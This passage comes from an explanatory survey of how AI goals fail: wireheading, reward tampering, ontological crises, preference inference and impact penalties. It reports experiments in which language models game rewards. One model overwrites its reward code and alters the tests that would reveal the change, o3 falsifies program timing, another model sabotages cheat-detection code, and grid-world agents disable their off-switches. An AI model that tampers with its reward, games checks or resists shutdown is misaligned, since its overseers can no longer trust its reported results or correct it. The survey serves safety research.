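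u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × u_q(*h*, *z*)

where *z* ranges over the possible sequences of internal states. The agent estimates what is really going on and scores that.

In one of his examples, the agent's sensor shows a bit that takes a new random value only every fourth step. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit. With working sensors, it knows the bit on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. It can overwrite its sensor reading, as with a delusion box. If it keeps doing so, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

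Hibbard generalises that such agents need accurate estimates, and so need accurate observations. He concedes that this reason no longer applies in a deterministic world once the agent has learned an accurate model. The agent still has a more basic reason not to tamper with its sensors. Its model represents the sensor and the bit separately, so it predicts that overwriting the sensor will not change the bit. It therefore has no motive to fool its sensors, though it may also have no motive to protect them.

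Two LessWrong writers took a similar route. In *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, Alex Mennen proposed giving U the program that the world runs on, together with the agent's actions. In place of AIXI's total reward, each candidate program *q* contributes

2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × U(*q*, actions)

to the score of a plan. Mennen wrote that with this formulation there was "no danger of the agent wireheading". Heinisch replied in the comments that it worked only if the designers could specify which environments contained delusion boxes and the like. She developed the point in *Save the princess*, where designers who want a hero score the observations a hero would have, and get an agent that saves a princess in *Super Mario*. Her post proves that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function will not build a delusion box, but the proof assumes that the designers have identified every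 world in which one is possible and scored it correctly. The lemma shows where the difficulty lies without reducing it.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later confirmed that basing utility on the state of the world does not guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion. If the state includes the agent's self-delusion, and the utility function values the reward as the deluded agent perceives it, the agent gets full utility by deluding itself. Hibbard said his utility functions were different in spirit from this one. His examples do escape the problem, because their utility depends on the bit itself, not the agent's reading of it.

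An agent might also rewrite its utility function. Orseau and Ring's "Simpleton Gambit" offers an agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a program that takes the same default action forever. Heinisch compared three agents and preferred one that adds up the scores given by whatever function it will hold at each future step. She calculated that this agent would accept the gambit if the promised utility outweighed the loss by its present standards, and she invited readers to find flaws. One reader replied that the agent would try to acquire "big, easy utility functions". Someone in the same thread proposed an agent that predicts its later selves will follow their own functions but judges the results by its present one. That agent refuses the gambit. Heinisch helped correct the equations and said she liked the result, though the agent was no longer really AIXI. Hibbard had similarly proved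 that his agent would not rewrite its utility function, assuming that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

### When the model no longer contains the goal

A goal written in terms of a world model depends on how the model represents things. In Hibbard's proposal, the designers cannot know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they supply descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and the agent searches the model for a match. Hibbard acknowledged that the agent may not find one, in which case it may fail or may keep learning in case a match appears later.

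Peter de Blanc, also at the Singularity Institute, had published an analysis of this problem in May 2011, before Hibbard's paper. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses "ontology" for an agent's model of what exists, and "ontological crisis" for what happens when a better model leaves the old goal undefined. Suppose an agent that uses a classical physics model has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that predicts better, but in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can no longer determine how good a state is.

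De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applying the old utilities. A program searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. He tested this method on an agent that believes its corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

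The best translation from ten runs matches the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It matches the new second and fourth squares to the old second and third, and splits the new middle square almost evenly between those two old squares. The first row below gives the scores for de Blanc's case. The second applies his translation to a different goal, standing on the old third square.

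| Goal in the old model | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the first goal. With the second, the agent goes to the fourth square, which is correct if the programmer wanted it one step from the right-hand end but wrong if the programmer wanted it two steps from the left. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old corridor, so nobody had a reason to specify which one was meant. The translation chooses between them by matching the models' structure, which contains no information about what the programmer wanted.

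De Blanc called his method ad hoc and, for large models, computationally intractable. He noted that an agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its observations, as AIXI's does, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. He rejected this approach because a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. A goal that refers to the world resists such tampering but may lose its meaning when the model changes.

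Mennen's version seems to avoid the choice because its U already covers every computable world. A commenter on *Save the princess* objected that a real environment would be at least as complex as the AI inside it. The agent would then have only approximations of the world, chosen because they predict its sensor readings well, and there is no reason to expect them to also give the correct utilities.

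In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard replied to worries about the accuracy of models by arguing that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures first. His example was that he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. His reply addresses models that predict badly, but de Blanc's agent has trouble because its model has improved. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard granted that a utility function computed from a learned model only approximates what the designers intended. Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed defences in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain level of ability.

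### Later theory

Later researchers distinguished between ways an agent can tamper with its reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three: rewriting the code of the reward function, influencing the users who train a learned reward model, and manipulating the inputs to the reward function. It uses "wireheading" only for rewriting the code, a narrower meaning than usual. It writes the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is a setting the agent may be able to change. In its example, a square in a grid world switches such a setting between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it.

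Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams that include the agent's decisions and its reward to work out when tampering helps the agent towards its goal. They give design principles against tampering with the reward function and with its inputs, and argue that combining these principles removes both incentives. One principle is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function, much as the agent that refuses the Simpleton Gambit does. Another is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. This is close to Hibbard's repair, so it is also hard to specify what in the agent's model the goal refers to.

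### Tampering by trained language models

The theory concerns agents that maximise by definition. Experiments with language models test whether training produces anything similar.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a task in which it could edit a mock copy of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward. Without having been trained to do so, it overwrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never overwrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

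In 2025, the evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had tampered with or exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference arose because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of these tasks, o3 was asked to speed up a program and instead altered the timing so that the program appeared fast.

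Later that year, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examined tampering during training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks known to be vulnerable. One trick was to end the program early with an exit code that signals success, so the test system recorded a pass. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other situations. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated.

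These cases have the same form as the reward button, since a timer or a set of tests can measure the right thing until the model interferes with it. The evidence for the mechanism that Ring and Orseau described is weaker. Their reinforcement learner takes the box whenever it is confident enough that the box exists, whereas Denison's model passed up nearly every opportunity to tamper with its reward. METR was testing o3, not training it, so a false score brought the model no reward. A simpler explanation is that training had reinforced tricks that raise scores, and o3 kept using them. MacDiarmid's team observed this kind of reinforcement directly, in a different model that had already been trained on text describing the tricks.

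A model that cheats out of habit can still plan within a task. To falsify a timer, it has to work out how the scoring operates and what would change the result. The 2011 argument assumes an agent that values reward for its own sake and would seize control of it in any setting, and the experiments do not show that models are like this. The effect of MacDiarmid's instruction also fits poorly with a fixed desire for reward. The same cheating earned the same reward with or without the instruction, but the model behaved very differently afterwards depending on whether it had been given the instruction.

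## Goals inferred from what people do

An AI that infers what people want from their behaviour has no reward button to press, and its designers don't have to choose a sign of happiness for it to maximise. Freeman's 2007 paper, *Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence*, proposed such an AI and included code. The AI estimates each person's utility function from what they do, then chooses its actions by how much they would help or harm each person.

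### Weighing gains against harms

Freeman gave each person two coefficients. The AI multiplies a person's gain by the compassion coefficient and a person's loss by the respect coefficient, then adds up the results. If everyone has the same coefficients, *c* for compassion and *r* for respect, an action scores

*c* × (total gains) − *r* × (total losses)

Only the ratio of *r* to *c* affects the AI's choices. The table sets *c* to 1 and uses invented utilities. Doing nothing scores 0, so the AI acts only when acting scores above 0.

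| Action | Gains | Losses | *r* = 1 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a possession from one person and give it to another who values it slightly more | 11 | 10 | 1 | −89 | −989 |
| Repair a roof, with some noise for the neighbours | 50 | 2 | 48 | 30 | −150 |
| Stop a mugging | 300 | 20 | 280 | 100 | −1,700 |
| Tax a town to vaccinate its children | 500 | 60 | 440 | −100 | −5,500 |

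With equal coefficients, the AI takes the possession. Freeman called this "Robin Hood" behaviour and pointed out that the AI might redistribute internal organs as well as money. People with high status would want to get rid of such an AI. With *r* at 100, the AI does none of the four things, because nearly every action harms someone a little. Freeman's example was his own metabolism, which uses up oxygen that other people could have breathed. An AI with a similar metabolism, and with respect but no compassion, would probably kill itself to avoid doing this harm.

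Freeman wanted a ratio high enough that the vast majority of people would be no worse off for the AI's existence, but low enough that the AI would still try to prevent most violent crime. In the mugging row, the victim gains 300 if the AI steps in and the mugger loses 20, so the AI steps in only if *r* is below 300 / 20 = 15. Freeman guessed that the right ratio might be around 10. To find the actual figure, he suggested showing the AI videos of violent crimes and comparing its estimates of what the victims lost and the attackers gained.

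### Fox's questions about weights and time

Joshua Fox, another SL4 reader, asked why the scheme needed two coefficients, since a single weight for each person seemed to cover both ideas. Freeman correctly replied that a single weight makes respect equal to compassion, which brings back the Robin Hood behaviour. Freeman also ruled out respect lower than compassion, saying only that the consequences were difficult to understand. One consequence is that an AI that scored each move separately could move a possession back and forth between two people for ever. If *r* is 0.5, for example, moving it from someone who values it at 10 to someone who values it at 9 scores 9 − 5 = 4, and moving it back scores 10 − 4.5 = 5.5.

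Fox had also asked how the AI would decide where one transaction ends and the next begins. This matters whenever the two coefficients differ. Suppose the AI takes apples that a grocer values at 5 and leaves money the grocer values at 6. If the AI treats this as one transaction, the grocer gains 1. If it treats taking and paying as separate transactions, the grocer's part of the score is 6 − (10 × 5) = −44, and the AI may never buy anything.

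Fox suggested that exponential discounting might settle such questions, along with the question of how far ahead the AI should look. Freeman agreed that it would remove the odd behaviours Fox had listed, but said it would add others. Suppose the AI discounts utility by 10% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year, and the price of a given benefit stays the same. Money that the AI invests for a year then buys 1.2 times as much benefit, and each unit of benefit counts for 0.9 times as much, so waiting a year makes the money worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much to the AI. Waiting ten years makes it worth 2.16 times as much. The AI therefore postpones every benefit for as long as these rates last. Freeman's design did not include discounting, so the example is an objection only to Fox's suggestion.

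Freeman wanted a fixed time limit because he did not know how to keep the AI's search finite without one. He later defended such a limit on LessWrong, arguing that an AI that stopped counting after 1,000 years would not leave behind a galaxy due to explode a year later, because people don't want to live in a galaxy like that. His argument works only if the inferred utility functions cover what is about to happen to people, not just how their lives have gone so far.

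### Tuning the numbers to fit the cases

Peter McCluskey, the blogger who took up the SL4 criticisms in December 2007, complained more generally that the scheme "fiddles with parameters to get special-case results that fit our intuitions", when a general solution would be more likely to work in conditions nobody has yet imagined. One of his examples was Freeman's concern about whether the AI would pay the grocer. McCluskey argued that if property rights are good for people, an AI that understood people's utility functions would discover this for itself. If it discovered something better, he saw no reason to object, provided other checks on the AI showed nothing wrong.

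The table shows the danger. A ratio of 10 gives the answers most people would want in the first three rows, but it makes the AI refuse to vaccinate the town's children. Lowering the ratio to 8 fixes that row, since 500 − (8 × 60) = 20, but there is no reason to expect 8 to work for a fifth case. Freeman's message to Fox, written two days before McCluskey's post, contains a partial defence. He had a general aim, that few people should end up worse off, and a way to measure the ratio. But the measurement relies on violent crime, a case he chose because he was already sure of the answer.

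McCluskey made the same criticism of Freeman's handling of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of Heaven outweighs any earthly cost. Freeman worried that the AI would become hard to predict if it considered Heaven and Hell when deciding about buying apples. McCluskey thought people were more likely than a rational AI to misjudge the wager. The criticism is weaker here because the scheme caps all utilities, and the cap also serves other purposes. With a maximum utility of 1,023, a one-in-a-million chance of Heaven can add only about 0.001 to an expected utility.

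McCluskey's alternative was to trust the AI's reasoning about what would serve people's utility functions. That is reasonable if the AI has inferred those functions correctly, but McCluskey said he had found no clear explanation of how it would infer them. If the inference is unreliable, familiar cases like the grocer are among the few ways people can check it.

### Dai's objections to the inference

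Dai raised two problems with the inference in November 2007. One was circularity. What a man wants when he asks the AI for an apple depends on what he expects the AI to do, which depends on what he thinks the AI believes about his expectations, and so on. Freeman answered that the AI goes through this loop only once. It considers many possible explanations of people's beliefs and goals, weighted by the speed prior, which favours short programs that run quickly. Each explanation includes a guess at what the man thinks the AI will do. Any further reasoning about reasoning happens inside that guess, and the preference for simple explanations limits it. Freeman's reply shows that the procedure gives a definite answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is what the man wanted.

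Dai's other objection was that nobody can simply add up different people's utilities. The post *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example with three possible states of the world, which one utility function scores 0, 1 and 3, and another scores −1, 1 and 5. The second function is twice the first minus 1, so both describe the same preferences. If another person scores the states 2, 1 and 0, adding those scores to the first function's gives 2, 2 and 3, and the third state has the highest total. Multiplying that person's scores by ten doesn't change their preferences, but the totals become 20, 11 and 3, and the first state now has the highest total.

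Freeman replied that his AI measures everyone on the same scale of whole numbers, say from 0 to 1,023, and discards any explanation that goes outside it. He added that people make such comparisons all the time, and that anyone would agree that one person's desire to stay alive tomorrow is greater than another's desire to eat dinner. He argued that since people can do this, some algorithm can too. But this does not show that his algorithm is the right one. The limit also leaves some of Dai's ambiguity in place. A utility function that runs from 0 to 100 still fits on the scale after it is multiplied by 10, and it explains the same behaviour. The choice between these versions changes the person's influence by as much as the entire respect coefficient, and it depends only on the prior.

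Stretching everyone's utilities to fill the scale would remove this ambiguity but create another problem, which Freeman worked out in a later LessWrong discussion. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, Alice wants a cookie so much that she scores living without one at 0.1 and dying at 0.05. Bob dislikes Alice, and with no cookies available, he scores her being alive at 0.8 and her being dead at 0.9. The total is 0.9 if she lives and 0.95 if she dies, so the AI kills her. Because her desire for a cookie takes up most of her scale, her preference for living counts for only 0.05, less than Bob's 0.1 preference for her death.

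A respect coefficient of 10 would protect Alice from Bob, because her loss would count as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 against his gain of 0.1. But six people who disliked her as much as Bob does would gain 0.6 in total, which outweighs her loss.

### Wanting something and pursuing it badly

In the same discussion, another reader asked what a utility function would mean if people mostly follow evolved habits and respond to how a choice is presented. Freeman answered that an AI meant to do what people want must treat them as wanting something, and he invited better ideas. His answer does not explain how the AI could tell a person's goals from their mistakes.

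Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents the person's goals, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The person's policy is then *p*(*R*). They assume the AI knows this policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. The AI must then split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

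Suppose that a woman always chooses tea over coffee. Two of the possible explanations are:

| What she wants (R) | How she chooses (*p*) | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Tea 1, coffee −1 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Drinks tea |
| Tea −1, coffee 1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Drinks tea |

The second line reverses both the reward and the planner. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat the negative of that reward. Then −*p* applied to −R gives the same policy as *p* applied to R, in every situation the woman could face. An AI that accepts the second line will bring her coffee and regard her protests as further evidence that she pursues her goals badly.

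In fact every reward function fits her behaviour, because her planner might ignore the reward and choose tea regardless. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how much an AI could lose by guessing wrong. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the worst possible shortfall. The half comes from comparing R with its reverse, −R. Suppose outcomes range from −100 to 100 under R, and the AI's plan scores 20. If R is correct, the plan falls short by 80. If −R is correct, it scores −20 and falls short by 120. The two shortfalls always add up to 200, so at least one is 100 or more.

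### Why simplicity does not help

Freeman's AI was supposed to choose between explanations of human behaviour by preferring simple ones, but Mindermann and Armstrong show that some of the worst explanations are among the simplest. The same preference normally works in science, where endless theories fit any set of data and most are needlessly complicated.

Any planner and reward that fit the woman's behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three bad explanations are almost as simple as this limit allows. In the first, she wants nothing and just acts as she does, so an AI that believed it would have no reason to help her. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She then never makes a mistake, and even her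 typing errors are what she wants. The third reverses both the reward and the planner, so everything she does is the worst thing she could have done.

The correct explanation is probably much longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. The paper's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include many facts like this. It would also have to settle which choices count as mistakes, which people disagree about even within one culture.

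If the correct explanation is 100 bits longer than a bad one, the universal prior favours the bad one by a factor of 2^100. The reversed explanation, by contrast, is about as long as the correct one. Even a five-bit gap would make one of them 32 times as probable as the other, but the correct one isn't guaranteed to be the shorter.

The argument has a gap, because Mindermann and Armstrong prove only that the bad explanations are simple. They conjecture that the correct one is longer, and support this with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Length also depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the correct explanation could be a single 0. They therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code. This is a mild assumption, and designing the special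 language would require already knowing the answer that the AI was meant to find.

If the code in Freeman's scheme specifies how people plan, the scheme relies on an assumption that no observation can confirm. If the AI has to infer both how people plan and what they want, its preference for simple explanations may lead it to one of the bad ones. The speed prior also takes running time into account, but all three bad explanations run quickly once the AI has a program that predicts the person.

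### What later methods assume

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, usually avoids the problem by assuming that people are roughly rational. In a common version, the probability that a person takes an action is proportional to exp(*v*), where *v* is the action's value to that person. This rules out the reversed planner, but it treats mistakes as random. Mindermann and Armstrong note that repeated mistakes make the inference less accurate.

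If a smoker would rather quit, so that smoking is worth 1 less to her than not smoking, the formula predicts that she will smoke only 27% of the time. If smoking were worth 1 more to her, the prediction would be 73%. Each cigarette therefore multiplies the AI's odds that she prefers smoking by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7. After 30 cigarettes in a row, those odds have grown by a factor of about ten trillion, so more data makes the AI more certain that she prefers smoking, even though she would rather quit.

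Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced in 2016, changes the person's role. The person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot has to learn it from what the person does, so the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal it. Researchers now call these games assistance games. It is a separate question whether the robot's uncertainty would also lead it to accept being switched off.

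Suppose a woman values apples at 52 pence and pears at 48. She packs two pieces of fruit while the robot watches, and the robot then packs either 100 apples, 100 pears or 60 of each. If she were packing only for herself, she would choose two apples, worth £1.04, over one of each, worth £1.00. But the robot might then infer that she strongly prefers apples and pack 100 of them, worth £52. If she packs one of each, she gives up 4 pence, but the robot packs the mixed load, which is worth £60, or £8 more.

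The robot can draw the right conclusion only if it knows how she chooses. If it expects her to be informative and she packs two apples out of habit, it packs the wrong load. The game rules out the reversed planner by assuming that the person is trying to raise the shared reward. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is therefore consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's result. It supplies an assumption of the kind they say is necessary, and the robot's conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption.

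Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues applied assistance games to a much larger setting in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps a person build in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible structures the person has in mind. It uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and the reward, and plans with those predictions. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and the people it worked with needed fewer actions to finish. The experiment shows that the method can be practical even when the assistant is uncertain about a huge number of possible goals. The method still needs an accurate model of how people act, and people have less opportunity to act against their own wishes when building a house than when smoking.

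A model of how people choose would not be enough if people never face most of the choices that matter. People care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem and proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, if someone takes a medicine because it prevents strokes, an AI can infer that they would also value a better way to prevent them, even one that does not exist yet. This assumes that some human values follow rationally from others. That seems right for the medicine, but the smoker's behaviour shows that people do not always act on what follows from their values.

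Human writing contains much of the missing information, including which habits people would like to break. Mindermann and Armstrong noted that people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and concluded that people must share assumptions that they can't get from observation alone. A language model can learn to make the same judgements. Developers who use those judgements to set an AI's goals must still assume that what people write about their wishes is a good guide to those wishes, but even the order in which questions are asked can change what people say they value.

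## Goals limited to a place, a task or a small effect

Since it is so hard to write down everything people want, some authors hoped that an AI would do very little if it cared only about something small, such as one garden or one correct answer, because it seemed to have no reason to take over the world. But limiting what an agent values does not limit the means it uses. The agent loses nothing by destroying something that U ignores.

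### Caring about one region

In the LessWrong thread *The Friendly AI Game* (2011), readers posted AI goals for others to find flaws in. The thread began with a proposal from a London meeting for an AI that cares only about a small area. A reader called Cipergoth answered that the AI would probably convert the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area.

Suppose an AI values only a garden, and demolishing the nearby town would supply materials that raise the garden's score from 100 to 101. An AI that also valued the town at 1,000 would leave it standing. The garden AI would demolish it, because it would gain 1 and lose nothing it values, so narrowing its goal has removed the town's only protection.

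Slepnev suggested limiting the AI's beliefs as well. His AI would live in a simulated world such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. It would be certain that no other world existed, and would want only to spell out the answer to a formal question at one spot on the grid. One reader replied that the AI might build helpers that did not share its certainty, and that these could work out that an outside world existed and overthrow the AI. Another pointed out that an AI with no knowledge of our world could not translate a book into Finnish or advise anyone on making money.

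### Wanting only to answer questions

Commenters in the same thread considered an "oracle", an AI whose only goal is to answer yes-or-no questions correctly. One said it would turn the solar system into computing hardware before answering a hard question. Another said it would alter people so that they asked easy questions as fast as possible. A third imagined a culture in which people reproduced until they were close to starving and asked the oracle very simple questions five times a day.

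How the designers write U determines which of these happens. Suppose that U is 1 for a correct answer to the current question and 0 otherwise. If the AI is 90% sure of its answer now and would be 99.9% sure after using the whole solar system, seizing the solar system raises expected utility from 0.9 to 0.999, and nothing in U counts against doing so. If U is instead the number of correct answers, the AI maximizes it by getting as many questions as possible, and easy ones take the least work. This requires an AI that can influence the questions. A language model whose training scores its answers to a fixed set of questions cannot improve that score by making people ask easier ones.

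Capping the goal does not help much either. An AI whose goal is to make just one paperclip can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, and a reader of Armstrong's posts noted that making a second would raise the probability of success. A maximiser with no other goal will pursue even a tiny gain of this kind.

### Armstrong's penalty

People usually want an AI to do its task, in the words of Taylor et al. (2016), "without doing anything drastic". Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, tried to put this condition into the AI's goal. The AI maximises

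U − *w* × D(world, baseline)

where D is the distance between the world that results and a baseline world, and the weight *w* sets how much that distance matters. D is meant to cover everything that U leaves out. The baseline doesn't have to be ideal. As a commenter on the LessWrong post *The problem of pseudofriendliness* observed, a great deal of effort has already gone into making the world suit people, so random changes are likely to be bad.

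Armstrong's baseline was a world without the AI. A "master" AI writes the code for a "disciple" AI, which will do the actual work. A random event X then either delivers the code (X = 1) or erases it (X = 0), and the master compares its predictions for the two cases:

D = Σ |P(*f* | X = 1) − P(*f* | X = 0)|

where *f* ranges over possible futures. Almost no exact future is likely in both cases, because only one of them contains a working disciple. Armstrong therefore suggested grouping futures that agree on a huge number of measurements, such as every country's GDP and the volume of sewage pumped through every city. He admitted that an AI might take over the cosmos while leaving these figures much the same.

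His next version, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), places the disciple in a box with tools and blows up the box after an hour. U is 1 if the disciple makes at least one paperclip, and D covers only what happens after the explosion. Doing nothing scores 0, while making a paperclip scores nearly 1 because its effects end with the box. Taking over the universe makes the paperclip slightly more certain but brings a large penalty. If the AI can foresee more consequences than its designers expected, D rises and it does nothing, which Armstrong considered a safe way to fail.

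One commenter objected that the AI might very carefully take over the universe to keep people from learning that it had made a paperclip, since they might act differently if they knew. A heavier penalty would discourage this, but might also discourage making the paperclip. Armstrong replied that D depends on what the AI can predict, not on what people notice, so a secret takeover would be penalized as much as an open one. He also stipulated that nobody would observe the AI or be likely to detect the paperclip. That removes the motive for hiding the paperclip, but it also means that nobody can use the AI's work.

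Armstrong then looked for ways to get useful work from such an AI. In *High impact from low impact* (2015), two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser aimed at an asteroid. Each reasons as if the other's signal will be scrambled, so it expects the laser to miss and sees no impact in giving the right coordinate. Both coordinates are therefore correct, and the laser hits the asteroid. Armstrong noted that either AI could also create another agent that behaved well if the signal was scrambled and "completely crazily" if it was not.

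### Undoing good effects and blocking other people's changes

Yudkowsky had objected to the 2012 post, arguing that an AI with a large penalty to minimise would use enormous power to force the world back towards the baseline. In his example, someone asks an oracle AI whether a program halts, and the answer "YES" makes them sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the oracle breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

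Christiano defended the general approach, though he doubted that it could be made useful. He pointed out that the AI can always do nothing, so if U lies between 0 and 1, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers therefore need only a penalty D that exceeds 1 for massive intervention. He added that D depends on the AI's beliefs, and that one sneeze hardly changes the probability of a hurricane, because countless other random events matter as much.

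The second point addresses the hurricane example but not the underlying objection. The commenter wedrifid replaced the sneeze with consequences that an AI could foresee, in which the answer proves a theorem that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Yudkowsky suggested another case, in which the answer causes a researcher's relationship to end and the oracle does everything it can to reunite the couple. As a fallback, Christiano proposed counting only effects outside the box during the next hour and destroying everything in the box except a short answer. Yudkowsky asked what the impact penalty contributed, since the short horizon, the short answer and the destruction of the computer seemed to provide all the safety. Christiano called the scheme a formal version of "stay in the box".

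Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used a small grid to reproduce the incentive to undo good effects. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break at the end unless the agent takes it off, which earns the agent 50 points. The episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the baseline is the world in which the agent never acts, and an invented penalty takes 2 points from the agent for each step on which the vase's condition or position differs from that world.

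| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the vase off and leave it | 50 | 2 × 20 = 40 | 10 |
| Take the vase off, then put it back to break | 50 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 42 |

The agent collects its reward and then lets the vase break, because a broken vase matches the baseline.

Using the starting state as the baseline avoids this, since the vase was intact at the start, but it makes the agent block changes made by others. In a second test, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer restore the starting state. The agent can reach its own goal just as quickly if it takes the sushi away, so even a small penalty gives it a reason to do so.

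The remedy was the "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. In the vase example, suppose the agent now loses 2 points, once, for each action that changes what happens to the vase. Leaving the vase safe scores 50 − 2 = 48, and putting it back is a second such action, which lowers the score to 50 − 4 = 46. The person eats the sushi whatever the agent does, so the agent loses no points for that.

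Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0 for the bad outcome to 1 for the best. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.98 in the vase test and 0.8 in the sushi test. Several penalties with the wrong baseline lowered the score to 0, even with the best of eight weights chosen for each. With the stepwise baseline, every penalty scored well in both tests.

### Measuring distance by what remains possible

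The distance measure caused separate problems. Earlier methods asked how hard it would be to return to the baseline. After any irreversible act the answer is that it is impossible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability looks at every possible state *s* instead:

D = average over *s* of max(reach from baseline − reach from current state, 0)

"Reach" is 1 if *s* is the agent's current state and falls towards 0 as *s* takes longer to get to. In a test where the agent had to move a box out of its way, this measure led it to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck. The older measure failed that test with every baseline.

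Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_*i*(*a*) be the most reward the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent's reward for *a* becomes

R(*a*) − λ × Σ |Q_*i*(*a*) − Q_*i*(∅)| / Σ Q_*i*(∅)

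An action that ruins the agent's ability to pursue many random goals will probably also ruin its ability to pursue the goal its designers intended. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent that is about to be switched off from disabling the switch to keep its abilities.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests on small grids. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet that was already moving.

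| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
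| Attainable utility, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The full version had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test because disabling the switch made little difference until later. When λ was above 1, the version without a model never reached its goal.

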